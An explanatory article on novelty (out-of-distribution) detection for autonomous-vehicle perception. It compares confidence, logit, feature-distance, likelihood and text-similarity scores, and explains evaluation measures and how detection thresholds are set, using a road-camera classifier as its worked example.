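# Novelty detection in perception systems: why similarity and confidence thresholds fail, and what checks of structure add

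## Deciding what should count as novel

Novelty detection means noticing that an input lies outside what a system's training covered. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) divides an autonomous system into four stages. Sensors capture the surroundings, perception components turn the readings into concepts that describe what is there, a planner predicts what may happen and chooses a course of action, and low-level controllers carry it out. Novelty detection matters a great deal in perception because the planner relies on that description, and a wrong label can lead to a wrong manoeuvre.

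A road camera's software might cut out each object in view and pass the picture to a classifier, a neural network trained on three classes, cars, trucks and cyclists. For each picture, the network computes one raw score per class, called a logit. The softmax formula then converts the logits z into probabilities by dividing exp(z_k) for each class k by the sum of exp(z) over all the classes. These probabilities add up to one whatever the picture shows. If a horse walks onto the road and the logits are 1 for car, 2 for truck and 4 for cyclist, the probabilities are about 4%, 11% and 84%, and the software reports the horse to the planner as a cyclist.

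The network is working as designed. It was trained only to tell the three classes apart, and it has no output for "none of these". *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained on cars and trucks that confidently labels a dog a truck, because the features that separate trucks from cars happen to match some of the dog's features. Developers often build such models on the closed-world assumption, which is that inputs met in use come from the same distribution as the training data. This assumption does not hold on roads.

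A novelty detector adds a second output. It gives each input x a familiarity score S(x), which is high for familiar inputs and low for novel ones. The detector accepts x if S(x) ≥ τ, where τ is a threshold, and rejects it if S(x) < τ (*In or Out?*, 2023). When the detector flags the horse as novel, the system drops the label "cyclist" but still does not identify the horse. Hodge and colleagues list possible responses to a flag: a human steps in, the system falls back to some safe behaviour, or engineers later update the data and the model.

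Most of the literature calls familiar inputs "in-distribution" and novel ones "out-of-distribution". Related work uses the terms open-set recognition, anomaly detection and outlier detection. Researchers disagree about which inputs a detector should flag, which these terms obscure.

### Four cases on one road

The horse is the easy case because it is a semantic shift, a change in what the picture shows. None of the classifier's labels is correct for a horse, so the detector should flag it.

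The task determines what counts as a separate class. Suppose a camera system classifies the first bus it encounters as a truck. This matters little if a planner only uses the label to keep well back from large vehicles, but a toll system that charges trucks by the kilometre would bill the bus incorrectly. Hodge and colleagues describe a similar dependence in a hospital, where a cleaning robot and a medicine-delivery robot encounter different distributions of inputs in the same building because their jobs differ.

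Now put a cyclist in fog. This is a covariate shift: the picture looks different, but "cyclist" remains the correct label. In symbols, the distribution of inputs p(x) changes while p(y|x), the probability of each label given the input, stays the same. Night driving, a new camera and a blurred lens belong here too. (Usage is not settled. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) uses covariate shift as another name for any change in the inputs, new classes included.)

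Under a common benchmark rule, the detector should not flag the foggy cyclist. *COOkeD* (2025) states that detection is for semantic shift, such as an unseen class, and that covariate-shifted inputs, such as the cyclist in fog, count as familiar because the classifier ought to be able to handle them. Existing detectors often flag such inputs anyway. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) tested seven detection algorithms and found that all of them ranked a significant share of covariate-shifted images as less familiar than images of unseen classes.

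Anthony, Liang and colleagues, who work mainly on medical images, reject the rule in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026). Some covariate shifts hide, distort or remove the cues the task needs. They argue that if the classifier still outputs the right label in such cases, it does so by coincidence, and nobody should trust the result. They concede that shifts range from harmless to ruinous, with no universal boundary. This seems right for the road camera, where an image should count as novel if fog reduces the rider to a grey smear, but not if mist leaves the rider's outline visible.

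A third position is that a monitor should discard wrong predictions, whether or not the input resembles the training data. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue for this in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*. An experiment on aircraft landing illustrates how much detecting errors can differ from detecting unfamiliar inputs. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, trained a network to find the runway in synthetic images and then added artificial fog to 2,212 test images. Even in the heaviest fog, the network was wrong on only 29.3% of them.

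One monitor checked four simple properties of each image, such as brightness and the amount of edges, against their usual range in training. It caught nearly all the failures, letting errors through on only 1.2% of the images. But it also rejected correct results on 66.6% of the images, and about one image in twenty remained in use. Another monitor compared the network's logits with those from past correct detections. It rejected correct results on only 9.0% of the images but let errors through on 21.3%. The authors consider heavy rejection acceptable for corruptions that are rare in practice, but they also judge that current monitors leave a system available too seldom for safety-critical use.

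In their runway task, whether fog counts as novel can also depend on the specification, which excludes it. Engineers call the conditions a system is designed for its operational design domain, and a foggy image lies outside this one even when the network finds the runway perfectly. Hodge and colleagues use traffic signs to distinguish inputs outside the domain from inputs the model hasn't learned. A Chinese sign is outside the domain of a car developed for Europe, while a rare European sign that appeared in only a few training images is inside it, even though the model may not have learned it. Both should be flagged, but only the European sign means that the developers need to add training data.

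The next road user is a cyclist half hidden behind a parked van, with only a helmet and one handlebar showing. The label is still correct, so this too is a covariate shift, though an object hides the cues instead of weather. Confidence and similarity scores tend to fall in such cases. *Familiarity-Based Open-Set Recognition Under Adversarial Attacks* (Enevoldsen, Gundersen and colleagues, 2023) reports Dietterich and Guyer's explanation that these scores detect the absence of familiar features, not the presence of new ones. A hidden wheel therefore affects the scores in much the same way as a wheel that was never there. The camera should not treat the half-hidden rider as a new kind of thing, but it may well need to report that it cannot see enough. The sensible response to that report is to slow down and look again in the next frame, although another look would not help the camera name a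 horse.

The last case is a home-built vehicle with a truck's cab, a bicycle's wheels and handlebars in place of a steering wheel. The camera has recorded each component (a meaningful part, such as a wheel or a cab) many times, but never in this arrangement. This is called compositional novelty. It also occurs between whole objects, as when a cyclist rides along the roof of a moving truck. Dario and colleagues classify new attributes of known classes and atypical interactions between objects as semantic shift, along with unseen classes.

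That filing works for the home-built vehicle, which has no correct label. It works less well for a truck lying on its side across two lanes. "Truck" is still the right label, but a planner built to assume that trucks move along their lane badly needs a warning. A bicycle strapped to the back of a car is also an unusual arrangement, but it needs no warning as long as the camera does not report a cyclist. Whether to flag something therefore depends on whether the planner's next action relies on an assumption that no longer holds, rather than on whether the label is correct or the arrangement is unusual.

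### New in the world, new to the sensor

All four cases mix two questions: whether something in the world is new, and whether the sensor's reading of it is new. *Towards a Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty* (Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues, 2021) separates them. In its theory, a world state w contains whatever facts the theorist decides to include. The agent never has access to w itself, only to an observation x = P(w), where the perceptual operator P represents the sensors and any processing of their data before the agent receives it. A record E contains the world states the agent has encountered so far, whether or not the agent remembers them.

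Two functions then measure difference. D_w compares two states as they are in the world, and D_o compares them as they appear after passing through P. Each has its own threshold, δ_w and δ_o. A new state w′ is

- a world novelty if the smallest D_w(w, w′), taken over all w in E, is greater than δ_w;
- an observation novelty if the smallest D_o(w, w′), taken over the same record, is greater than δ_o;
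- an agent novelty if the agent cannot match the observation to any of its internal states, or assigns it to a state reserved for novel inputs.

Both functions depend on the task, so two things that plainly differ may have a dissimilarity of zero if the difference doesn't matter to the task. This is how the mathematics accounts for the example of the bus and the toll system. A horse that the network classifies as "cyclist" does not meet the definition of an agent novelty, because the agent did find a state for it, even though it was the wrong one.

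Because the two measures are separate, something can be novel by one and not the other. Boult and colleagues call it imperceptible novelty when the world state is new but the observation is not. Their example comes from CartPole, a standard control exercise in which an agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on it. The agent observes only the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and angular speed. Adding a second cart that the agent cannot observe and that does not touch the first, then changing its pole, changes the world but not these four numbers.

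A road version would be a life-size photograph of a cyclist on the back of a van, seen squarely from behind by a single camera. The object is new, and for driving it matters that it is flat and attached to a van. Its pixels could be almost the same as a real cyclist's. If they are, no score computed from that image can separate the two, because P discarded the difference. Only a change to P would help, such as adding a sensor that measures depth.

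In faux novelty, the world state is familiar, but the observation is new or the agent treats it as new. An example from the paper is a transmission glitch that puts errors into a static scene the system has already viewed. In driving, a failing camera cable could scramble the image of an ordinary parked car.

Whether fog creates a world novelty depends on what the theorist includes in w. If w lists only road users, a cyclist in the first fog the camera records is at most a faux novelty. If w also includes the weather, the same cyclist is a world novelty. The theory permits both choices, but its user must make one. Much of the benchmark dispute over covariate shift seems to come from two camps that have chosen differently without stating their choice.

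Whether a novelty matters is a separate question, which the theory answers with regret, the loss from the agent's action minus the loss from the best available action. In CartPole, moderate changes to gravity or to the strength of the push left the performance of an agent optimised for the original world unchanged, but a steady sideways force on the cart clearly worsened it. Boult and colleagues call a novelty with minimal regret "managed". They call it a "nuisance" when the regret in the world and the regret in the observations disagree significantly, and they advise test designers to avoid such cases or account for them. Nobody can compute regret until the unknown thing has become known, so it can only help to judge afterwards which flags were worth raising.

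The record E also makes novelty relative to experience, so the thousandth horse a system sees is not novel. *A Framework for Characterizing Novel Environment Transformations in General Environments* (2023) instead defines novelty as a difference between two environments, regardless of what any agent has encountered. The relative definition is the useful one for a detector that has to judge inputs against its own training.

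### Two errors and two measures

Once a team has decided which inputs its detector should flag, the detector can still flag a familiar input (a false novelty) or accept a novel one as familiar (a missed novelty, which Enevoldsen and colleagues also call "false familiarity"). For the road camera, a false novelty might cause needless braking for an ordinary cyclist in light mist, while a missed novelty lets the horse through to the planner as a cyclist.

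Suppose the team tests the camera on 1,000 familiar and 200 novel objects, with these invented results:

| | Accepted as familiar | Flagged as novel | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar objects | 950 | 50 (false novelty) | 1,000 |
| Novel objects | 60 (missed novelty) | 140 | 200 |

The team has set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of the familiar objects. FPR95 is the share of novel objects that the detector accepts at that setting, here 60 out of 200, or 30%. A lower FPR95 is better. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) shows that the standard error of this estimate is at most 1/(2√n) for n novel images. For 200 objects that is about 3.5 percentage points, so another detector at 27% would not be clearly better.

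The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) needs no threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen familiar input scores higher than a randomly chosen novel one, with ties counting half. Suppose three familiar objects score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two novel ones score 0.6 and 0.3. Of the six pairs of one familiar and one novel object, the familiar object scores higher in all but one (0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is a perfect ranking.

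A detector in use runs at one threshold, and the detector with the best AUROC may not score best on a false-positive measure. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents trained by trial and error, compared detectors on nine kinds of anomaly. The same detector scored best on both measures for eight of the nine.

The term "false positive" can also confuse readers who compare papers. *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (2023) points out that some papers treat familiar inputs as the positive class and others treat novel inputs as positive. A false positive is therefore a missed novelty (one of the 60 in the table) under the first convention and a false novelty (one of the 50) under the second.

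The same confusion affects FPR95. *OOD-RL-Bench* counts anomalies as positive, sets the threshold so that the detector catches 95% of them, and reports the share of clean inputs that raise an alarm. The road camera would then have to catch 190 of the 200 novel objects, which would require a higher threshold and cause more false alarms, perhaps 400 among the 1,000 familiar objects. Its FPR95 would be 40%, the share of familiar objects flagged as novel, instead of 30%, the share of novel objects accepted as familiar. *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (2025), a survey, presents both versions together.

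When a paper reports a 95% threshold, it is safer to check which group the 95% refers to than to rely on which class the paper calls positive. For example, *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a set of medical imaging benchmarks, calls novel samples the positive class but sets its threshold at 95% of the familiar data. AUROC is less of a problem because its value stays the same if a paper swaps the two classes and also reverses the direction of the score.

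## Scoring an input by confidence or similarity

The easiest way to get a familiarity score is to reuse numbers that the classifier already computes. Before its final step, the network turns the picture x into a long list of numbers called features, h(x). The final step computes one logit for each class k as a weighted sum of these features plus an offset, z_k = w_k · h(x) + b_k, where the weights w_k and the offset b_k are learned in training. Some scores use the logits to measure how strongly the picture matches each class, while others use the features to measure how close the picture is to the training pictures. Engineers can add both kinds to a trained network without retraining it.

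### Scores from the logits

Maximum softmax probability (MSP) is the probability of the predicted class:

S_MSP(x) = max_k exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The maximum softmax probability (MSP) is the confidence figure that the road camera already reports, 84% for the horse. *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) credits Hendrycks and Gimpel with observing that well-trained networks tend to give familiar images higher values than novel ones. Li and colleagues object that MSP only shows how sure the network is of its choice among the familiar labels.

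Maximum logit ignores the other classes and keeps only the strength of the best match:

S_max(x) = max_k z_k

The energy score adds up the evidence for all the classes. In the form that *MM++* (2026) gives, it is

S_energy(x) = T log Σ_k exp(z_k / T)

where T is a setting called the temperature, equal to 1 in the examples below. A picture gets a high energy score if it matches the familiar classes strongly in total, even when two of them match about equally well.

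A more recent score, LogitGap, comes from Liang, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They observed that familiar images tend to have a higher top logit than novel ones and lower logits for the remaining classes. LogitGap is the average distance between the top logit and the rest. With the K logits sorted from largest (z′_1) to smallest (z′_K), it is

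S_gap(x) = (1 / (K − 1)) Σ_{j=2..K} (z′_1 − z′_j)

When there are many classes, the lowest logits are mostly noise, so the method averages over only the N largest, where N defaults to a fifth of the number of classes.

Four invented pictures from the road camera show how the scores disagree. The first and third are familiar.

| Picture | Logits (car, truck, cyclist) | MSP | Maximum logit | Energy | LogitGap |
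|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxy off-road car (familiar) | 4, 3.5, 0 | 0.62 | 4 | 4.49 | 2.25 |
| Mattress on the road (novel) | 2, −3, −3 | 0.99 | 2 | 2.01 | 5 |
| Cyclist in mist (familiar) | −1, 0, 3 | 0.94 | 3 | 3.07 | 3.5 |
| Horse (novel) | 1, 2, 4 | 0.84 | 4 | 4.17 | 2.5 |

For the boxy car, the exponentials of the logits are 54.6, 33.1 and 1, which add up to 88.7. MSP is 54.6/88.7, or 0.62, and energy is log 88.7, or 4.49. Confidence is low because the car and truck logits are close, although the object is plainly one of the two. The mattress matches no class well, but it matches trucks and cyclists even worse than cars, so confidence is 99%. MSP therefore ranks the mattress as much more familiar than the car, while maximum logit and energy correctly rank the car as more familiar.

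They get the other pair wrong because mist makes a real cyclist match the "cyclist" class less well than the horse does. MSP ranks the two correctly because the horse also looks a little like a truck, which lowers the network's confidence.

The pattern follows from how the scores are defined. Let r = log(1 + Σ exp(z_j − z_best)), where the sum covers every class except the one with the highest logit. The value of r is near zero when that logit is far above the others, and it grows as others approach it. Energy equals the maximum logit plus r, and the logarithm of MSP equals −r. A second class with a logit close to the highest therefore raises energy, lowers MSP and leaves maximum logit unchanged. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* (2025) also attributes the difference between energy and MSP to the sign of one term, and finds that the better choice depends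 on the network. Energy accepted the fewest novel images with MobileNetV3, a compact network, while maximum logit accepted the fewest with a Swin Transformer.

LogitGap gives the same result as MSP on both pairs, so it is wrong about the mattress and right about the horse. Adding the same amount to every logit changes neither score, so neither can detect when a picture matches all the classes poorly. The proof that LogitGap accepts no more novel inputs than MSP holds only if the softmax temperature exceeds 2(K − 1), which is 1,998 for 1,000 classes. Networks are normally trained at a temperature of 1. The case for LogitGap therefore depends on experiments, which show consistent but modest gains. On a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, it lowered the average FPR95 from 37.2% with MSP to 34.9%.

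All the logit scores can fail on the same novel images. Li and colleagues tested classifiers on photographs of striped patterns. The classifiers had been trained on ImageNet-1k, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, none of which is "striped". MSP, maximum logit and energy all detected the novel images about as well as guessing.

### Scores from the features

The Mahalanobis score measures how far a picture's features lie from the nearest class, in units that reflect how much the features normally vary. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, set out the steps. Engineers first average the features of all training images in each class k to get a class mean μ_k. They then subtract from every training image the mean of its own class and compute one covariance matrix C from the differences, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. For a new picture,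 the squared distance to class k is

d_k(x) = (h(x) − μ_k)ᵀ C⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_k)

and the score is S_Maha(x) = −min_k d_k(x), so that a short distance gives a high score.

Suppose there are only two features, which vary independently with variances of 4 and 0.25. A picture that differs from the class mean by 2 in only the first feature has a squared distance of 2²/4 = 1. A picture that differs by 2 in only the second has a squared distance of 2²/0.25 = 16. Both pictures are the same Euclidean distance from the mean, but the second is much more unusual.

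The method assumes that each class forms a bell-shaped (Gaussian) cloud and that all the clouds have the same shape. Müller and Hein found that many networks violate this badly, partly because the length of the feature vector varies much more than the assumption allows. Their remedy, Mahalanobis++, scales every feature vector to length one by replacing h(x) with h(x)/‖h(x)‖ throughout. On NINCO, a hand-checked set of images from outside ImageNet's classes, this cut the share of novel images accepted from 58.2% to 31.3% for one Swin network. An older variant, the relative Mahalanobis score, subtracts d_0(x), the distance to a single cloud fitted to all the training images, from each d_k(x).

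The nearest-neighbour score assumes nothing about the shape of the classes. It compares the picture with individual training examples:

S_kNN(x) = −‖h(x) − h_(k)(x)‖

Here h_(k)(x) is the k-th closest set of training features. With k above 1, a single stray training picture cannot make a novel object look familiar, but the system has to store the training features and search them for every input. Both distances also have problems in high dimensions. *CORE* (2026) points out that the estimate of C can fail, and that a few training points can become the nearest neighbours of many others, so that novel inputs seem close to familiar ones.

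### Likelihood from a generative model

The Mahalanobis score is closely related to a probability. If each class is Gaussian with covariance C, the log density of class k at h(x) is −½ d_k(x) plus a constant, so the nearest class has the highest density.

A generative model can score familiarity without a classifier. Developers train it on familiar images to assign a probability density p(x) to any image, then use S(x) = log p(x) as the familiarity score, which is again a single number per input. Li and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which generative models gave novel images higher likelihoods than familiar ones. This happened even though the score seems better suited to the task than confidence, since it describes the training data rather than the differences between classes.

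One explanation is that the region of highest density can contain almost none of the data. Take 1,000 independent features, each with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The density is highest where all of them are zero, but nearly every sample lies about 32 units (√1,000) from that point. If zero stood for mid-grey, a blank grey picture, which looks like no street scene, would have a higher density than any real street scene.

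A deeper problem is that p(x) does not account for how likely x would be if it were novel. By Bayes' rule, the probability that x is novel depends on the ratio p(x | novel)/p(x), which p(x) alone does not determine. Li and colleagues illustrate this in one dimension, with familiar values centred on 0, novel values centred on 2, and a variance of 1 for both. A model that fits the familiar data perfectly peaks at 0, and its likelihood gives an AUROC of about 0.86. A wrong model that peaks far to the left gives about 0.92, because its likelihood is lower for values further to the right, which in this example are more likely to be novel. But choosing that model would require knowing where the novel values lie.

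p(x) also depends on the units. Storing brightness on a logarithmic scale changes p(x) and can change which picture has the highest density, but it doesn't change the ratio.

Li and colleagues also found the conflict in real features. They fitted one Gaussian per class to the features of an ImageNet classifier, then deliberately worsened the fit by making the covariance more spherical. Detection improved steadily as the fit got worse. Testing whether an input is typical, instead of whether its density is high, would deal with the blank grey picture, but "typical" has several definitions, and Li and colleagues consider the choice among them potentially arbitrary.

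### Similarity to words

CLIP and similar models learn from pictures paired with text. One network converts pictures into lists of numbers and another does the same for text, and training makes a picture and its own caption point in nearly the same direction. To build a classifier, a developer only has to type in the class names. The similarity between picture x and name t is the cosine of the angle between their lists, and *Fi-ImageNet-1k* converts it into

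a(x, t) = exp(cos(x, t) / T), with T = 0.01

The usual score, maximum concept matching (MCM), is MSP with these similarities in place of the exponentiated logits:

S_MCM(x) = max_k a(x, t_k) / Σ_j a(x, t_j)

MCM has the same weakness as MSP. If the horse has a similarity of 0.22 to "cyclist", 0.18 to "truck" and 0.17 to "car", its score is about 0.98.

Because the classes are only words, a developer can also add names of things that are not familiar classes. A method called NegLabel scores a picture by the share of its similarity that goes to the familiar names t_k rather than to these negative names n_m:

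S_neg(x) = Σ_k a(x, t_k) / (Σ_k a(x, t_k) + Σ_m a(x, n_m))

If the list of negative names includes "horse", with a similarity of 0.28, the score falls from 0.98 to about 0.003.

This works only if the list contains the right names. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* tested eight such models on 655 photographs that carried an ImageNet label but that experts found to belong to none of its classes. Without negative names, the best score for each model accepted 77.8% of them on average. Adding 5,000 names from a general dictionary database lowered this only to 74.6%, while names of close relatives of each class, suggested by a language model, lowered it to 58.6%. With the true names of the novel objects, it fell to 13.8%. No detector could have those names in advance, but the result suggests that the models can distinguish novel objects from known ones well enough when given the right names.

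### How the scores rank

In 2022, logits looked like the better source for a novelty score. In *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, Dietterich and Guyer (2022) trained networks on some classes and treated others as novel. The methods they tested included DICE, which discards 90% of the weights in the final layer before computing an energy-based score. The methods had the following AUROC values.

| Dataset | Familiar / novel classes | Maximum logit | MSP | DICE | Mahalanobis |
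|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 6 / 4 | 0.883 | 0.878 | 0.868 | 0.597 |
| CIFAR-100 | 10 / 10 | 0.757 | 0.726 | 0.738 | 0.540 |
| ImageNette | 6 / 4 | 0.814 | 0.784 | 0.771 | 0.454 |
| ImageNet-1K, easy | 1,000 / 1,000 | 0.818 | 0.785 | 0.815 | 0.635 |
| ImageNet-1K, hard | 1,000 / 1,000 | 0.732 | 0.718 | 0.733 | 0.515 |

Maximum logit's lead over MSP on CIFAR-10 is much smaller than the variation between random splits of the classes (a standard deviation of about 0.03), and DICE matches maximum logit on the hard ImageNet split. Mahalanobis clearly did badly, with one value worse than guessing. Dietterich and Guyer had predicted that it would lose, arguing that maximum logit weighs the features differently for each class, while Mahalanobis uses the same weights for all classes.

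A year later, *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) compared 40 methods and found that no single one was best on every benchmark. When the novel images resembled the familiar ones, nearest neighbours had a higher AUROC than maximum logit on CIFAR-10 (0.906 against 0.875) but a lower one on ImageNet-1K (0.711 against 0.765). Mahalanobis still did worse than MSP, maximum logit and energy on all four benchmarks.

Müller and Hein's 2025 results reverse that order. Across 44 ImageNet classifiers, plain Mahalanobis had a lower average FPR95 than any of those three, and Mahalanobis++ was lower still, at 34.9%. The order also varies across later tests on other data. The table gives FPR95 in per cent.

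| Test | MSP | Maximum logit | Energy | Nearest neighbours | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Hein: average of 44 ImageNet classifiers | 52.7 | 49.0 | 53.0 | 48.9 | 42.5 |
| Müller and Hein: a standard ResNet-50 among the 44 | 72.0 | 75.8 | 95.9 | 67.8 | 49.5 |
| Liang, Hou and colleagues: ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10 | 37.2 | 48.2 | 48.3 | not tested | 38.1 |
| *Fi-ImageNet-1k*: ViT-B/16 | 78.3 | 74.4 | 74.5 | 83.5 | 69.2 |
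| *Fi-ImageNet-1k*: DINOv3-7B | 80.2 | 71.6 | 70.8 | 84.0 | 93.0 |

Mahalanobis gives very different results on networks that share the ResNet-50 design. *OpenOOD v1.5* tested one ResNet-50 on the same five sets of novel images that Müller and Hein later used, and Mahalanobis ranked behind the other four scores. On Müller and Hein's standard ResNet-50, it ranked first. On a third ResNet-50, trained with a contrastive method, Mahalanobis accepted 95.5% of the novel images, and Mahalanobis++ reduced this to 44.5%. Because the design is the same in all three cases, the difference must come from how each network learned its features, not from how new the design is.

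*CORE* describes logit scores as the most consistent across network designs. Müller and Hein's figures support this for MSP, which ranged from 27.0% to 72.0% over the 44 classifiers, but not for energy, which ranged from 22.6% to 95.9%, about as widely as Mahalanobis.

The ranking of methods can also change with the dataset. In the CIFAR-100 results reported in *RankOOD* (2025), MSP had a lower FPR95 than nearest neighbours on novel images that resembled the familiar ones (54.8% against 61.2%), but a higher one on novel images that did not, such as digits and textures (58.7% against 53.7%). Mahalanobis had a much higher FPR95 than either method on both groups.

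The choice of measure can also affect how two scores compare. In the CIFAR-10 test by Liang, Hou and colleagues, MSP beat maximum logit by 11 points on FPR95, but the two had almost the same AUROC (0.898 and 0.899).

ODIN, which Liang, Li and Srikant introduced in 2017, produced a large gain at first but did worse than plain MSP in a later test. It divides the logits by a high temperature, shifts each pixel slightly in the direction that raises the top probability, and then computes MSP. On one network trained on CIFAR-10, it cut the share of novel images accepted from 34.7% to 4.3%. Its developers had tuned the temperature and the size of the shift on 1,000 images from the same novel dataset, although they reported that the choice of tuning images seemed not to matter. In the 2025 test by Liang, Hou and colleagues, which used a different network and other novel images, ODIN accepted an average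 of 63.8% of novel images, compared with 37.2% for plain MSP.

How hard the novel images are can matter more than the choice of score. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026) applied a Mahalanobis score without class labels to features from DINOv3, a family of networks that learn from unlabelled images. With the large version, the AUROC averaged 0.994 over nine pairs of familiar and novel datasets. On *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, the ordinary Mahalanobis score on the much larger DINOv3-7B reached only 0.708. The best of the 21 scores tested on that network reached 0.810, and all 21 accepted at least 64.4% of the novel images. The road camera's developers can therefore use a published ranking to shortlist scores, but they still have to compare those scores on their own network, with novel objects that resemble cars, trucks and cyclists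 as closely as those the camera is likely to record.

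## Setting the threshold

Developers usually choose the threshold τ using only familiar data, because they have plenty of it and few novel examples. They set aside, say, 1,000 familiar objects that the network did not train on, compute their scores, and choose τ so that 950 of them score at or above it.

This procedure fixes the false novelty rate at about 5%, as long as later familiar objects resemble the ones set aside. It doesn't limit how often novel objects are missed, because the calculation uses no novel objects. *ASAT* (Yamada, Vishwakarma and Vinayak, 2025) reports that on a standard benchmark with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, such thresholds accept between 32% and 91% of novel images as familiar. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, 2024) proves that in some settings no method can learn to detect novel inputs reliably, and gives conditions under which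 learning is possible.

### Two overlapping curves

Suppose that familiar and novel scores each follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the familiar mean lies d above the novel mean. A threshold 1.645 below the familiar mean flags 5% of familiar objects. It misses a share Φ(1.645 − d) of the novel objects, where Φ(z) is the share of a normal curve below the point z standard deviations above its mean. The AUROC is Φ(d/√2).

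| Distance between means (d) | AUROC | Missed novelty at 5% false novelty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | 74% |
| 2 | 0.92 | 36% |
| 3 | 0.98 | 9% |

The detector accepts more than a third of the novel objects despite an AUROC of 0.92. Moving the threshold reduces one type of error but increases the other. At d = 2, a threshold that misses only 5% of novel objects flags 36% of familiar ones. Keeping both error rates at 5% requires the means to be 3.29 standard deviations apart, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.99.

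The distance also varies among kinds of novel object. If mattresses score three standard deviations below familiar objects and horses only one, the same threshold misses 9% of the mattresses and 74% of the horses. The familiar data are identical in both cases, so developers cannot use them to predict the miss rate.

### How common novelty is

Suppose 100 of the 10,000 objects the camera records are novel, and the detector has a false novelty rate of 5% and a missed novelty rate of 60%. It flags 495 of the 9,900 familiar objects and 40 of the 100 novel ones. Only 40 of the 535 alarms, or about 7%, are correct.

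Lowering the threshold until false novelty is 1% cuts the false alarms to 99. But if the scores for familiar and novel objects follow normal curves of equal spread, missed novelty rises to 82%, so the detector catches about 18 novel objects instead of 40. The share of alarms that are real doubles to 15%.

If 2,000 of the 10,000 objects are novel, the original threshold gives 1,200 alarms, of which 800 are real. Most alarms are now correct, but the "familiar" labels are less reliable because the detector also accepts 1,200 novel objects. These make up nearly 14% of the objects passed to the planner as familiar, compared with 0.6% before.

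Whether the threshold should change with the share of novel inputs, π, depends on how the developers state their aim. Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, derived the best possible rule for several aims. If the developers set limits on the two error rates, the best rule does not depend on π. If they instead assign a cost to each outcome, it does. Let c₁ be the cost of flagging a familiar input, c₂ the cost of accepting a novel one and c₃ the cost of correctly flagging a novel one. The best rule flags x when

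r(x) + (c₂ − c₃) · π/(1 − π) · p(x | novel)/p(x | familiar) > c₁

where r(x) is the expected cost of a wrong label if x is familiar.

The best threshold depends strongly on π. Suppose d = 2, r(x) is ignored, and the penalty for missing a novel object is 20 times the penalty for a false flag, with no penalty for correct flags. If 1% of objects are novel, the best threshold flags 3.6% of familiar objects and misses 42% of novel ones. If 20% are novel, it flags 42% of familiar objects and misses 3.6% of novel ones. In practice, developers know neither π nor p(x | novel), and Franc and colleagues concede that the penalties are hard to set because they often come in different units.

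The LifeCLEF plant identification challenge of 2016 showed the same dependence in real photographs. *Plant identification in an open-world (LifeCLEF 2016)* (Goëau, Bonnet and Joly, 2025) describes a test of 8,000 pictures that people had submitted to a plant identification app. The entrants had trained their systems on 1,000 species, and 42% of the test pictures showed something else, such as other plants, mushrooms or food. The organisers scored each system by mean average precision, which is high when the system's most confident identifications of each species are correct.

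A Belgian team entered one system with three different confidence thresholds. On the official test, the system scored 0.703 with a threshold of 0.15, 0.692 with 0.20 and 0.669 with 0.25, so the most lenient threshold did best. As the organisers then removed pictures of the known species, increasing the proportion of novel pictures, the strictest threshold came to score higher than the most lenient one. The winner of the official test, which used a separate threshold for each species, also fell behind quickly. A Turkish team had trained a second network to separate plant pictures from other photographs, and this approach worked best when the proportion of novel pictures was moderate, but not when it was high.

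When only a quarter of the pictures showed known species, no system scored above 0.45, compared with 0.83 for the best system on known species alone. Part of this drop would occur even if both error rates stayed the same, because precision falls as the share of novel pictures rises. The reversal between two thresholds on one system is better evidence that no single setting suits every level of novelty.

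### Rules that use only familiar data

Some developers compute the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the familiar scores and set τ = μ − kσ. If the scores follow a normal curve, k = 1 flags 16% of familiar inputs, k = 1.645 flags 5% and k = 3 flags 0.13%. *DetectViT* (2026), which detects images containing an attacker's hidden trigger, uses three standard deviations after checking that the scores of clean images are roughly normal. It can set its thresholds from as few as 64 clean images, which is too few to find the lowest 0.13% of scores by counting.

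The saving depends entirely on the shape of the curve. If the shape is unknown, the mean and standard deviation guarantee only that at most 1/(1 + k²) of familiar inputs fall below a threshold set k standard deviations under the mean, which is 10% for k = 3. Softmax confidence fits the normal assumption poorly because it tends to pile up near 1 with a long tail below.

Schreiber and Driggs-Campbell (2025), in *Do You Know the Way?*, use such a rule without attaching an error rate to it. Their field robot compares each camera image with the images a person has already labelled. The robot stops and asks for a label if the distance to the nearest labelled image exceeds the mean of such distances by a chosen multiple of their spread. The software then recomputes the threshold. The multiple controls how readily the robot asks for a label.

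With a single threshold, the false novelty rate can also differ widely between classes. Suppose the road camera's familiar data contain 9,000 cars, 800 trucks and 200 cyclists. A threshold that flags 300 cars, 40 trucks and 160 cyclists has the intended false novelty rate of 5% overall, but it flags 80% of the cyclists.

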